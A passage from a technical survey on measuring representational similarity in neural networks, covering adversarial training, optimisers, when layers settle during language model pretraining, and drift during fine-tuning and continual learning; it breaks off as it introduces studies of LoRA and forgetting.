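Similarity was very low between a standard and an adversarially trained network of the same design. The closest comparison to a seed baseline is between networks of different widths. On adversarially altered images, two networks trained by the same method were very similar in their early layers and diverged towards the end. When one was standard and the other adversarially trained, similarity fell sharply right after the first layer. The nine ImageNet objectives, by contrast, left the early layers nearly unchanged. This difference would be expected if a regulariser mainly affects the layers near where it acts, but the fine-tuned ResNets are a counterexample, since augmentation changed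 their late layers most.

Cianfarani and colleagues also made heatmaps with representations of unaltered images on one axis and of adversarially altered copies of the same images on the other. In standard networks, the two sets of representations were similar for up to the first third of the layers, then became less similar until the score was near zero at the output. In adversarially trained networks, they stayed similar until roughly the last ten of about 80 recorded layers.

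*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) also finds greater similarity between layers after adversarial training, whether or not the networks learn from labels. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) uses a different score, "frame CKA", which compares how layers respond to small changes around an image rather than how they arrange different images. By this measure, adversarial training makes a network's layers less similar to each other, and heavy augmentation does the same to a lesser extent. The two results are compatible because adversarial training targets the response to small changes, and layers can differ in that response while arranging images in much the same way.

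Ordinary CKA can also miss such differences between models. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) compares networks by whether they ignore the same changes to an image. In the second-to-last layer, this agreement was lower when the networks were trained differently, but CKA was high in every comparison. These high scores are hard to reconcile with the low ones that Cianfarani and colleagues report, though differences in layers and architectures may explain the conflict. Claims about robustness are safer when they rest on direct measurements of how networks respond to altered images.

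### Weight decay and optimisers in transformers

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 use similarity heatmaps to compare weight decay, dropout or optimisers in transformers, and even fewer do so at several checkpoints. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists this as an open problem: in what sense do large models trained differently learn similar representations, and which measure should be used to decide this? Most of the recent evidence comes from measuring one model at a time.

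In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 language models of up to 4 billion parameters with different strengths of weight decay. They then trained linear probes on each layer to recognise a text's sentiment or topic. Stronger weight decay generally gave higher probe accuracy at every layer. If this reflects a change in how the layers arrange texts, a between-model map should differ from its seed baseline at all depths. The probe results can't confirm this, because a probe may improve through a small component of the representation that barely affects CKA.

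Han and colleagues' models add to the evidence that performance on the original task is a poor guide to transfer, though here more regularisation improved transfer. An OLMo-2 model with weight decay of 0.3 predicted text slightly worse than one with the default of 0.1 (validation loss of 2.621 against 2.609), but it did better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Han and colleagues fine-tuned whole models, whereas the large drops on Stanford Cars came from tests of frozen features.

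For optimisers, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, compared Adam and SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that equalises the size of an update across the directions of a weight matrix. They tuned the learning rate separately for each, and used three seeds. Their main measure of a layer was its effective rank,

effective rank = exp( −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ )

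where qᵢ is the share of the squared activations along direction i. It equals 1 if a single direction holds everything and k if k directions hold equal shares. Averaged over the 12 layers of a small vision transformer, it was 1.86 with Adam, 3.39 with SGD and 6.88 with Muon. In GPT-2, a small language model, it was 11.1 with Adam and 16.0 with Muon.

CKA maps between optimisers can mislead here, because with an effective rank near 2, one or two directions determine most of the score. As with block structure, the seed baselines for Adam and Muon could therefore differ even if both pairs of networks were equally similar in all other respects. Ruan and colleagues' definition of effective rank doesn't centre the activations, so part of the concentration may be a constant background that CKA would remove. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports another difference between optimisers, with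 much sparser activations under AdamW than under Muon.

*Frankenstein Optimizer* (2025) uses CKA to find when a network reaches its final form under different optimisers. It measures how closely the within-model map at each epoch resembles the map at epoch 50. This method can give too early an epoch, because a within-model map can stop changing before the layers do.

### When the models diverged

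A map of two finished networks records only where they ended up. Suppose that a layer scores 0.72 between an ordinary and a regularised network at the end of training. Quite different histories lead to that number, as these invented figures show:

| Epoch | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart from the start | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Drifting apart steadily | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
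| Apart only at the end | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

A regulariser may also change a layer early in training without the final map showing it, if the two networks' representations later become similar. Telling these cases apart requires checkpoints from both networks and a seed baseline at each epoch, because networks trained from different seeds can differ more early in training than at the end.

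Matching checkpoints by epoch can also mislead, because regularised networks often learn more slowly and a low similarity score at epoch 10 may only mean that one network is behind. Comparing every checkpoint of one network with every checkpoint of the other would reveal this, since a network that is merely behind would match an earlier state of the other. The problem also affects comparisons of finished networks. Kornblith and colleagues stopped training at the best epoch for each objective, which was 146 for softmax and 196 for squared error.

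Class separation does provide some evidence on timing. With softmax, it peaked early in training and then fell, while with the other objectives it levelled off or kept rising. The gap in the second-to-last layer must therefore have widened after the softmax peak, which the final heatmaps could not show.

Cianfarani and colleagues followed each network's layers over 100 epochs. Under both standard and adversarial training, the first two of three groups of layers were close to their final state after ten epochs. In the adversarially trained networks, the later layers began to change differently after about epoch 30, when the error on altered validation images started to rise. The curves can therefore be used to date the overfitting, but not the split between standard and adversarially trained networks, because each curve compares a network with its own final state, and two networks can settle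 equally early on different representations.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) perturbs a copy of a ResNet-20 at a chosen moment in training, finishes training both the copy and the original, and measures the angle between their final representations with CKA. Repeating this for different moments shows how late in training a small disturbance can still change the outcome. The results were closely similar with and without weight decay. The same design would work for a regulariser, switched on at epoch 1, 10 or 50 in separate copies of one network. If the copy switched at epoch 50 ends up as far from the original as the copy switched at epoch 1, early training can't explain the difference.

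## When layers settle in language model pretraining

Finding out when a layer changed requires checkpoints from throughout training, and few researchers can afford to train a large language model just to save them. Most studies therefore use checkpoints that a developer has published. These cover pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In the studies that report an order, early layers settled first, as they had in the image networks studied in 2017. The reported timing varies much more, from 4% of the way through training to the very end.

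### Public checkpoints

The Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, have between 70 million and 12 billion weights. EleutherAI trained them all on the same English text in the same order, for 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each. It saved checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. The closely spaced early checkpoints are useful because the models change a lot in the first thousand steps.

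The other main series is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 trained the OLMo 2 1B model, which has about a billion weights, on about 4 trillion tokens and published 267 of its checkpoints. A tenth of training is 30 billion tokens for Pythia and 400 billion for this model, so the same percentage of training covers different amounts of text.

### The update or the running total

The residual stream is the running total that skip connections carry through a transformer. Each layer first adds an update to the stream from attention, which moves information between tokens, and then one from a small feed-forward network (MLP), which processes each token separately.

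A heatmap can compare either the updates that layers add or the running totals, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the total that reaches a layer is the same at two checkpoints, but the layer adds a completely different update at each. Each update is half as large as the total, uses neurons that the total leaves empty, and varies over the inputs in an unrelated pattern. If the variance is spread in the same way in all three, the CKA between the two updates is 0, while the CKA between the new totals is 1/(1 + ¼²), or 0.94. A heatmap of running totals would show the layer as nearly settled even though its update had been completely replaced.

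Running totals can also preserve the effect of a single layer through the rest of the network. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) compares running totals in a language model that fills in masked words. CKA was 0.938 between layers 4 and 5, 0.162 between layers 5 and 6, and close to 1 between neighbouring layers after that. The paper uses the drop to look for a boundary between two kinds of representation. But one very large update at layer 6 would produce the same pattern, because it would stay in the running total whatever the later layers added. A map of the updates could distinguish the two explanations.

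Researchers also have to choose which tokens to record. In models like Pythia, only the last token can draw on the whole text. Some studies record just that token, while others use every token in a batch or one chosen word per sentence. When every token has its own row, much of the variation between rows probably comes from differences between words. A layer's representation of words could settle while its representation of whole texts was still changing.

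### Larger models approach their final state sooner

In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) studied why small language models often get worse late in pretraining. They ran about two dozen checkpoints from each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, on the last training batch. For each layer, they used linear CKA to compare the attention update at each checkpoint with the attention update at the end of training, and separately compared the MLP updates in the same way. These scores are the diagonal of a checkpoint-to-final map, computed on updates instead of running totals.

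After 20% of training, the average score in the 2.8B model was about 0.8 for the MLP updates and 0.7 for the attention updates, compared with about 0.5 in the 70M and 160M models. Earlier layers approached their final state first at every size. The larger models had higher averages because more of their later layers also settled early. The later layers of the small models only reached their final state towards the end of training.

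The models also differed in peak learning rate, which was 0.001 for the 70M model and 0.00016 for the 2.8B model, about six times lower. Larger steps could keep a layer changing for longer, so the learning rate may explain part of the difference in when their layers settle. Training one model size at two learning rates would separate the effect of learning rate from that of size.

The number of inputs also matters, because Diehl Martinez and colleagues give the ordinary CKA formula, which is biased upwards when neurons outnumber inputs. The last batch holds about 2.1 million tokens, and the bias would be negligible if each token had its own row. If the scores came from one sequence of 2,049 tokens at a time, unrelated random layers would score about 0.56 at the width of the 2.8B model and 0.20 at the width of the 70M model. That difference alone would make the larger model look more settled.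 It should already appear in the scores at step 0, before training, so those scores could be used to check for it.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues also examined whether the weights that write each update into the residual stream could explain why some layers settle early. They computed the effective rank of each weight matrix, which measures how many directions it effectively uses, as a share of the maximum. They counted a layer as settling early if its CKA reached 0.45 within the first 10% of training, and as high-rank if its share was at least 95% at the end. For attention, the correlation between these two yes-or-no labels was 1.00 in the 70M model and 0.73 in the 2.8B model. For the MLP, it fell from 0.63 in the smaller model to 0.11 in the larger one.

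The perfect correlation in the 70M model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model has only six layers. Depth could also explain the correlation. Early layers settle first at every model size, and in the small models the effective rank of the later layers tended to fall during training, so settling and effective rank would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe the link as purely correlational and propose raising the rank directly to see whether layers then settle sooner.

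### Only two layers converge under a stricter measure

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, followed the three smallest of these Pythia models with a different measure. Their method builds a dictionary of stored activations for each layer. The dictionary is similar to the sparse features that researchers also track across checkpoints, but takes less compute to build. The method goes through the activations in a fixed order and approximates each one as a weighted sum of a few activations already in the dictionary. If the squared error exceeds a threshold, it adds the new activation to the dictionary, labelled with the text and token that produced it.

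The labels make it possible to compare two dictionaries without matching any neurons. The similarity is the number of labels the dictionaries share, divided by the number of distinct labels in both together:

S = |D₀ ∩ D₁| / |D₀ ∪ D₁|

Leask and colleagues built a dictionary for every layer except the last, at every 10,000th step, and compared it with the dictionary from the final checkpoint. Similarity scores for the first two layers reached 1 during the last third of training. No other layer converged, and at the second-to-last checkpoint, the scores fell steadily with depth.

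This agrees with the CKA study on the order but not on whether the deeper layers ever settle. Part of the disagreement comes from the new score being stricter. Two dictionaries of 1,000 entries that share 800 score 800/1,200, or 0.67. The dictionaries are also built one entry at a time, so a small change that pushes one activation over the threshold can affect which later ones are added. The threshold applies to the raw squared error, so activations that only grew larger would change the dictionary, whereas CKA ignores overall scale.

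The measure tells layers apart well. Leask and colleagues repeated the layer-matching test on five copies of GPT-2 small trained from different random starts. The dictionaries identified the corresponding layer 88% of the time, against 69% for linear CKA and 50% for SVCCA. On GPT-2 medium, the figures were 89%, 61% and 44%. But the test only measures how well a score separates different layers, and a score can do that well while exaggerating small changes within one layer.

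### Neighbours settle before the overall shape

The earliest date comes from *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026), which compares Pythia-1.4B with Mamba-1.4B. Mamba reads text in order and keeps a fixed-size summary instead of using attention. The two models use the same tokens, so each row of one matrix has an exact counterpart in the other. The comparisons use running totals.

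One of their measures is the share of nearest neighbours that two layers have in common. For each of 10,000 tokens, they used cosine similarity to find the ten tokens with the most similar activations in each model, then counted how many the two sets shared. Two unrelated layers would share about 0.1% of their neighbours.

The other measure is a whitened version of CKA. Plain CKA depends mostly on the largest principal components, and transformers tend to have one very dominant component while Mamba spreads its variance more evenly. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz therefore rescaled the activations X of each layer with its covariance matrix Σ before computing CKA:

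X̃ = XΣ^(−1/2)

Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so CKA becomes a form of CCA and needs as many inputs as CCA does. With 2,048 neurons per layer and 10,000 tokens, random layers would score about 0.2. This baseline is the same at every checkpoint, so it can't explain a rise in the score during training.

By step 5,000, about 4% of the way through training, Pythia's layers already closely matched those of the finished Mamba on both measures, about as closely as they matched those of the finished Pythia. The structure that settles this early is therefore probably common to language models, and whatever is specific to the finished Pythia probably develops later.

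The overall distribution of the activations was still changing after tokens' nearest neighbours had largely settled. The share of variance in the first principal component, and a measure of how evenly the variance is spread, kept changing until about 25% of training.

Plain CKA should follow the slower process, because its score depends mostly on the dominant component. The 25% figure is close to the point when the 2.8B model's updates came to resemble their final state, but this may be a coincidence because one study measured updates and the other measured running totals.

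### Expansion and compression

The number of directions a layer uses doesn't approach its final value steadily. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the effective rank of the last token's representation in OLMo 2 and in Pythia models of up to 12 billion weights. They describe three phases:

- While the learning rate is still ramping up, the representation quickly collapses onto a few directions, and the model produces repetitive text.
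- The effective rank then grows to two or three times its earlier value.
- Finally, the variance concentrates in the leading directions again and the effective rank falls.

The OLMo 2 7B model showed signs of further expansion and compression later in its much longer training, so the third phase may not be the last. The same pattern appeared in intermediate layers. Effective rank therefore gives little evidence of the bottom-up order seen with CKA, but the two measure different things.

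Effective rank measures roughly how many directions a layer's representations use, but not which ones. In the first section's example of dog and car photographs, it rises from 1.38 at checkpoint A to 1.85 at B and falls back to 1.38 at C, yet the CKA between A and C is only 0.22. A layer's effective rank can also change a good deal while most tokens keep their nearest neighbours.

The phases coincide with changes in what the models can do. Li, Agrawal and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a simple program that looks up the longest matching phrase in the training data. Agreement peaked late in the expansion phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a benchmark of factual questions, rose mostly during the compression phase that followed. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases.

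A further test on SciQ removed principal components from the finished models' representations. Pythia-1B answered 83.8% of the questions correctly with its full representation and 84.9% without the ten largest components. With only those ten, accuracy fell to 22.5%. The largest components, which dominate a plain CKA score, were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this task. A checkpoint-to-final map based on plain CKA may mostly show when directions that the model doesn't need for such questions settle.

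Li, Agrawal and colleagues reproduced the phases in a small linear model with fewer neurons than tokens in the vocabulary, where some tokens were much more common than others. The model first learned to separate the common tokens, and later had to fit the rare ones into directions already in use. Removing either condition, or using squared error as the training objective, eliminated the compression. This makes their explanation plausible, although a real transformer is far from linear.

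### The effect of a falling learning rate

Some of the settling may come from the training schedule. Ashoff and Rodu (2026), in *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, studied OLMo 2 1B with 358 example sentences for different senses of words such as "break", "cut", "run" and "play". They recorded the word's representation in each sentence and compared the shape of this cloud of points between checkpoints. Their method links points within a growing distance of each other and records the distances at which clusters merge and loops appear and close. They then compared these records with a statistical test.

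In the main stage of pretraining, the cloud tended to move away from its untrained state, but it varied a lot between checkpoints. In the second stage, called mid-training, the learning rate falls steadily to zero. Ai2 ran this stage three times and averaged the resulting models. In each run, the structure varied while the learning rate was high and converged as the rate approached zero.

Almost any measure will show less change when the steps get smaller, so this convergence doesn't prove that the model had nothing left to learn. The uneven first stage is also hard to interpret. With only 358 inputs, a few unusual sentences could affect the result. Ashoff and Rodu also used the untrained model as their reference for that stage, and two checkpoints can be equally far from it and still differ from each other.

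Pythia's learning rate followed a cosine curve, which falls slowly at first. If such a curve ends at zero, the rate is still 90% of its peak after 20% of training, but only 25% after two-thirds. The 2.8B model's layers came to resemble their final state while the training steps were still large, which suggests that they slowed down for reasons other than smaller steps. The first two layers in the dictionary study converged in the last third of training, when smaller steps alone may have been enough to stop them from changing.

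### Settled representations and rising accuracy

In the image and recurrent networks of 2018, representations kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* reports the opposite for small six-layer transformers trained to answer geometric questions about 5,075 cities, each identified only by number. The models' representations of the cities formed in the first 15% of training and then stayed essentially fixed, while the error continued to fall and accuracy rose.

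The evidence for this is a series of plots of the leading principal components at six checkpoints, for three of the seven tasks. The third checkpoint is at exactly 15% of training, and the next is not until 37.5%. The plots wouldn't show a change in the smaller components, and the SciQ test shows that a task can depend on those. They also cover only layer 5 and only the cities. Accuracy could have risen because the model got better at using positions it had already learned, for example to calculate an angle.

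A linear probe trained at each checkpoint tests part of this. In the models trained on angles, the probe could recover some information about the cities' coordinates slightly before accuracy began to rise. CKA maps computed at each epoch, with and without the largest components, would show whether the rest of the representation was still changing.

### Why the dates differ

| Study | Model | Measure | When it settled |
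|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Artzy and Schwartz | Pythia 1.4B | Shared neighbours and whitened CKA | By about 4% |
| *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* | Six-layer map models | Plots of leading components | By about 15% |
| Diehl Martinez and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B | CKA of updates | Mostly by 20% |
| Ben-Artzy and Schwartz | Pythia 1.4B | Spread of variance | By about 25% |
| Diehl Martinez and colleagues | Pythia 70M and 160M | CKA of updates | Towards the end |
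| Leask and colleagues | Pythia 70M to 410M | Shared dictionary entries | First two layers in the last third, the others not at all |
| Ashoff and Rodu | OLMo 2 1B | Clusters and loops | As the learning rate reached zero |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as settled. A CKA of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, so the average update in the 2.8B model still differed noticeably from its final state after 20% of training. The dictionary study counted a layer as converged only when its score reached 1. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz looked for the point at which Pythia was about as similar to Mamba as to its own final state. The same layer could meet this last criterion at 4% of training, reach a CKA of 0.8 at 20%, and never meet the dictionary study's criterion.

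Differences in model size also make these results harder to compare. The late settling dates for Pythia come from models with at most 410 million weights, and the early ones from models with at least 1.4 billion. Nobody has yet compared all these measures on the same activations from the same checkpoints. Comparing them on one small and one large Pythia model would show how much of the spread in dates comes from the measures and how much from the models. Until then, a claim that a layer settles at 20% of training is hard to use without the measure, the threshold and the learning rate at that point.

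### The diagonal between different language models

Within-model maps can't show whether layers that settle in separately trained models settle on the same representations, even when the maps agree almost perfectly. *Logic Before Language* (2026), which studies language models first trained on formal derivations, compares such maps across three random seeds after 10 billion tokens of ordinary text and reports a correlation above 0.99. The layers within each model therefore relate to one another in nearly the same way, but layer 5 of one model could still arrange texts differently from layer 5 of another.

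Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, made between-model maps for every pair of 24 language models, which had 1 billion to 70 billion weights and came from five developers, including Google and Meta. The researchers ran 2,048 web texts through each model and recorded the last token's activations at every layer. They then scored each pair of layers by the share of each text's ten nearest neighbours that the two layers had in common, which would be about 0.5% by chance.

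The maps were brightest along a diagonal from the first layers of both models to the last, which means that layers were most similar at similar relative depths, not at the same layer number. Middle layers were about as similar between models as early and late ones.

In one of their examples, an article about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest texts. The texts had little to do with climbing, but many ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of Llama had ten completely different nearest texts and shared six of them with layer 40 of Gemma. The layers correspond only approximately in depth, since the first match is between a layer about a third of the way through Llama and one almost halfway through Gemma.

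The diagonal bends when two models differ greatly in depth. The early layers of Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) and Mistral-7B (32 layers) matched almost one to one, but a long stretch of Llama's middle layers corresponded to a few of Mistral's. Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model needs a similar number of layers to parse its input, while the more abstract work in the middle can be done in fewer layers. The heatmaps are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

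To check that the diagonals weren't due to chance, they compared the average score on the diagonal with the average elsewhere. A standard t-test would exaggerate the evidence, because cells in a row share a layer and neighbouring layers resemble each other. So they cut each map into overlapping 5 × 5 blocks and assembled randomly chosen blocks into 100,000 scrambled maps for comparison. This keeps the similarity between neighbouring cells but destroys any long diagonal. The difference between the diagonal and the rest of the real map was significant for every pair of models (p ≤ 0.005).

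The result depends on the inputs, however. When Wolfram and Schein used random strings of 100 characters, layers from different models still had many neighbours in common, but the diagonal disappeared. The early and late layers all resembled one another because they grouped strings that ended in the same characters, while the middle layers of different models were dissimilar. A bright cell between two models can reflect a superficial property of the inputs that many layers represent. The diagonal is better evidence of a shared sequence of representations, because one superficial property would make layers at many different depths look similar, not just those at matching depths.

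These models had all finished pretraining, so the maps don't show when the diagonal formed. In the comparison of Pythia with Mamba, the diagonal was already in place at step 5,000, with layers at similar depths sharing the most neighbours.

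## Drift during fine-tuning and continual learning

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further, usually on a smaller dataset. In continual learning, a network learns several tasks one after another. Both can cause catastrophic forgetting, a large drop in performance on things the network could already do. In a heatmap used to study forgetting, the natural reference is the model before the new training rather than the finished one.

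### The starting model as the reference

A start-to-current map compares the layers of the starting model with those of a later checkpoint. Its diagonal begins at 1 and usually falls as training continues. A low score on the diagonal shows that a layer's representation has changed, but not what it has changed into. The diagonal of a checkpoint-to-final map instead ends at 1.

In *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, Goerttler and Obermayer (2022) pretrained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned them on 5,000 images. They then used CKA to compare the fine-tuned representations with those of the pretrained network and those of the random network that pretraining had started from. After fine-tuning on house numbers, the representations were still closer to the pretrained network's, but after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 images with completely random labels,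 they were closer to the random network's. Goerttler and Obermayer conclude that the network had unlearned structure it couldn't use.

Early layers have been found to change less than later ones when a network trains from random weights, so their stability during fine-tuning is weak evidence that the pretrained features were worth keeping.

### Moved activations and changed relations

"Drift" can mean that an input's activation vector has moved, which lowers the cosine similarity between its old and new vectors. It can also mean that the relations between inputs have changed, which lowers CKA.

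If fine-tuning rotates all of a two-neuron layer's activations by 90 degrees, an input represented as (1, 0) moves to (0, 1), and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0. CKA between the layer's activations before and after fine-tuning is still 1, because it ignores a rotation shared by every input.

The photographs of dogs and cars at checkpoint C show how this affects a classifier. Suppose that, before the rotation, someone fits a simple rule that labels a photograph "dog" whenever the first neuron is positive.

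| Input | Before | After | Answer after the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | (1.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) | Car |
| Dog on snow | (1.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | Dog |
| Car on grass | (−1.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −1.5) | Car |
| Car on snow | (−1.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −1.5) | Dog |

The rule was always right before the rotation. It now separates snow from grass, so it is right only half the time, yet a CKA heatmap shows no change. The layer hasn't lost any information, since a new rule based on the second neuron would be perfect. The network may also still work if the next layer has adjusted.

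Steering, which adds a fixed vector to a layer's activations to change the model's behaviour, has the same problem. Adding (1, 0) moves a photograph's activations towards the dogs before the rotation and towards the snow afterwards.

CKA can also be low when cosine similarity is high. Adding 10 to every activation at checkpoints A and C leaves their CKA at 0.22, as in the first section, but makes the cosine similarity between each photograph's two vectors exceed 0.99.

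Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with a version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In each model, Nabi found the direction that separates 200 reasoning questions from 200 factual ones. Each direction separated the two sets essentially perfectly, but the cosine between the directions averaged only 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees. The change in direction matters for methods such as DiRL, which finds a direction of this kind once and keeps it fixed during training.

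Nabi used a publicly released trained model, so differences other than the reinforcement learning may have contributed to the turn. The questions were also easy to tell apart (a classifier using only their vocabulary was 96% accurate), so even a direction that is 63 degrees off might sort them well.

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) separates changes in a vector's length from changes in its direction. If the length changes by a factor ρ and the cosine between the old and new vectors is c, the squared distance moved, relative to the old squared length, is

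(ρ − 1)² + 2ρ(1 − c)

The first term is the change in length and the second is the change in direction. After seven rounds of training on new material, direction accounted for more than 96% of the squared drift in the language models studied. The training method that moved the representations of maths text furthest, by 97% of their original size, also improved the model's predictions of that text the most. Another method moved them less but had the lowest CKA, at 0.13, so which method drifted most depends on the measure.

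### Twenty tasks in a row

Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained ten ResNet-18 networks with each method, starting from random weights, on 100 ImageNet classes split into 20 tasks of five classes each. After every task, they ran the same held-out images from the first task through the network. They avoided batch normalisation because its stored averages shift with each new task, which would itself change the activations.

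With plain sequential training, the network quickly forgot earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, kept the representations nearly frozen, but the network learned later tasks poorly. Learning without Forgetting, which trains the network to reproduce its own earlier outputs, gave results between these two. With replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training data, the network retained the most and still learned the new tasks.

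With replay, accuracy on the first task stayed high while the activation vectors drifted steadily. CKA fell much less than the direct similarity between vectors. In the last three of the network's four stages, CKA was 0.87 to 0.97 between neighbouring checkpoints and about 0.68 to 0.80 between the first checkpoint and the last. The deepest of these stages was the least stable. Si and Qin conclude that much of the drift is consistent with changes that roughly preserve the relations between images, as a rotation does. Replay kept training the output layer on the old classes, so the output layer could adjust as the layers below it changed.

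In the first stage, by contrast, CKA was only about 0.64 even between neighbouring checkpoints, and it varied a lot between networks. Yet when Si and Qin compared activation vectors directly using cosine similarity, the early stages changed more slowly than the later ones. A large component shared by the activations for all images could explain both results, as in the example where 10 was added to every activation. Subtracting the average activation over images before computing the cosine would test this. The learning rate may also have contributed, because it returned to a high value at the start of every task.

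Si and Qin give the ordinary CKA formula, which is biased upward when there are too few inputs relative to neurons, and the first stage has about 200,000 neurons when flattened. This bias can't explain the first stage's low score, but it may have inflated the other scores. A shuffle test would show by how much.

In a further experiment, Si and Qin combined replay with a penalty for changing the first task's activations in the last two stages. A stronger penalty reduced drift and preserved accuracy on the first task, but the networks learned later tasks less well. The penalty applied to any change in the activation vectors, including a harmless rotation. Penalizing changes in CKA instead would allow rotations and might interfere less with learning later tasks.

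A similar pattern appeared in recurrent networks that learned 18 simple cognitive tasks, such as responding to a direction after a delay. When training replayed old tasks, accuracy was at least 0.95 in almost every test, although the correlation between the first and last checkpoints' activity fell to 0.59. So in both kinds of network, representations could drift a long way with little forgetting, provided that training kept revisiting the old tasks.

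### Which layers forgetting affects

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) traced forgetting to the layers near the output. They split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes each, trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on one and then the other, and used CKA to compare each layer's representations before and after training on the second task. The lower layers changed little, while the higher ones changed considerably.

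A map like this can't show by itself where the forgetting comes from, because each layer's output also reflects changes in the layers below it. Even if training altered every layer's weights by the same amount, the changes could accumulate and make the last layers look least stable. Ramasesh and colleagues therefore tested the layers directly by resetting some of them, after the second task, to the weights they had before it. Resetting the highest layers restored much more accuracy on the first task than resetting the same number of the lowest layers. They also found that freezing the lowest layers during the second task had little effect on how well the network learned it.

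EWC and replay both reduced forgetting in these networks and made the higher layers more stable. But Ramasesh and colleagues also describe a method that prevents forgetting while allowing arbitrarily large changes in the higher layers, so stability in those layers isn't necessary to avoid it.

Nor is it sufficient, as a simple model in the same paper shows. The model freezes all hidden layers after the first task and trains only the output layer on the second. With learning rate η, one training step changes the output for an old input x by

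Δf(x) = −η Σ Θ(x, x′) · ∂L/∂f(x′)

The sum runs over the new training inputs x′. Θ(x, x′) is the dot product of the hidden features of x and x′, and the last factor is the slope of the error with respect to the output for x′. If the new inputs share no features with the old input x, Θ is 0 and the output for x doesn't change. If the two tasks are identical, the extra training does no harm. Forgetting is therefore worst for tasks of intermediate similarity, and experiments that gradually blended one task into the other confirmed this. The network in this model can forget even though every hidden layer has a CKA of 1 throughout.

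Within-model maps also suggested that some tasks rely little on the last layers. In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the language models RoBERTa and ALBERT on 12 tasks. The maps had one bright block of early layers and another of later layers, with little similarity between the two. The researchers then removed the top few layers, and performance didn't suffer even without further training. To tell whether fine-tuning created the blocks, one would need maps of the same models before fine-tuning.

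Studies of more recent language models differ on which layers change most. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models with their fine-tuned versions. The largest changes were in the last tenth of the layers, where CKA was about 0.7 to 0.9. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) found larger changes in small models trained to answer questions about who did what to whom. CKA fell to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper layers, while the early layers stayed stable. By contrast, *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a large change in the middle layers, with average CKA between 0.41 and 0.61 after several rounds of fine-tuning.

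Drift can also be useful. In Griffiths and Musolesi's largest model, training the whole model gave an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 65.8, against 44.7 with the transformer layers frozen. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* suggests that which layers will change is partly predictable. The layers where CKA drops sharply in the original model's map were also the ones that fine-tuning changed most.

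### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model with far fewer trainable weights. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

In LoRA, B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, but LoRA at rank 8 trains only 12,288. Such a restricted update might leave the representations closer to where they started.

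In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025) tested how drift depends on the size of a restricted update. Unlike LoRA, their method trains a few rows or columns of each chosen matrix at a time, and "rank" means the number of rows or columns. They first trained RoBERTa for 100 steps on MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and then fine-tuned it on six language tasks at ranks 1, 3, 5 and 7.

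On MRPC and QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing), CKA with the starting model stayed high at every rank, and rank 1 was enough for good accuracy. On SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical), the upper layers drifted more and accuracy improved as the rank grew. The amount of drift therefore depended on the task as well as the size of the update. The 100 steps on MRPC had already prepared the model for MRPC and QQP, which makes the low drift on those tasks less surprising. The experiments measured performance only on the new tasks, so they don't show whether the runs with less drift also forgot less.

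Several studies have found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning:

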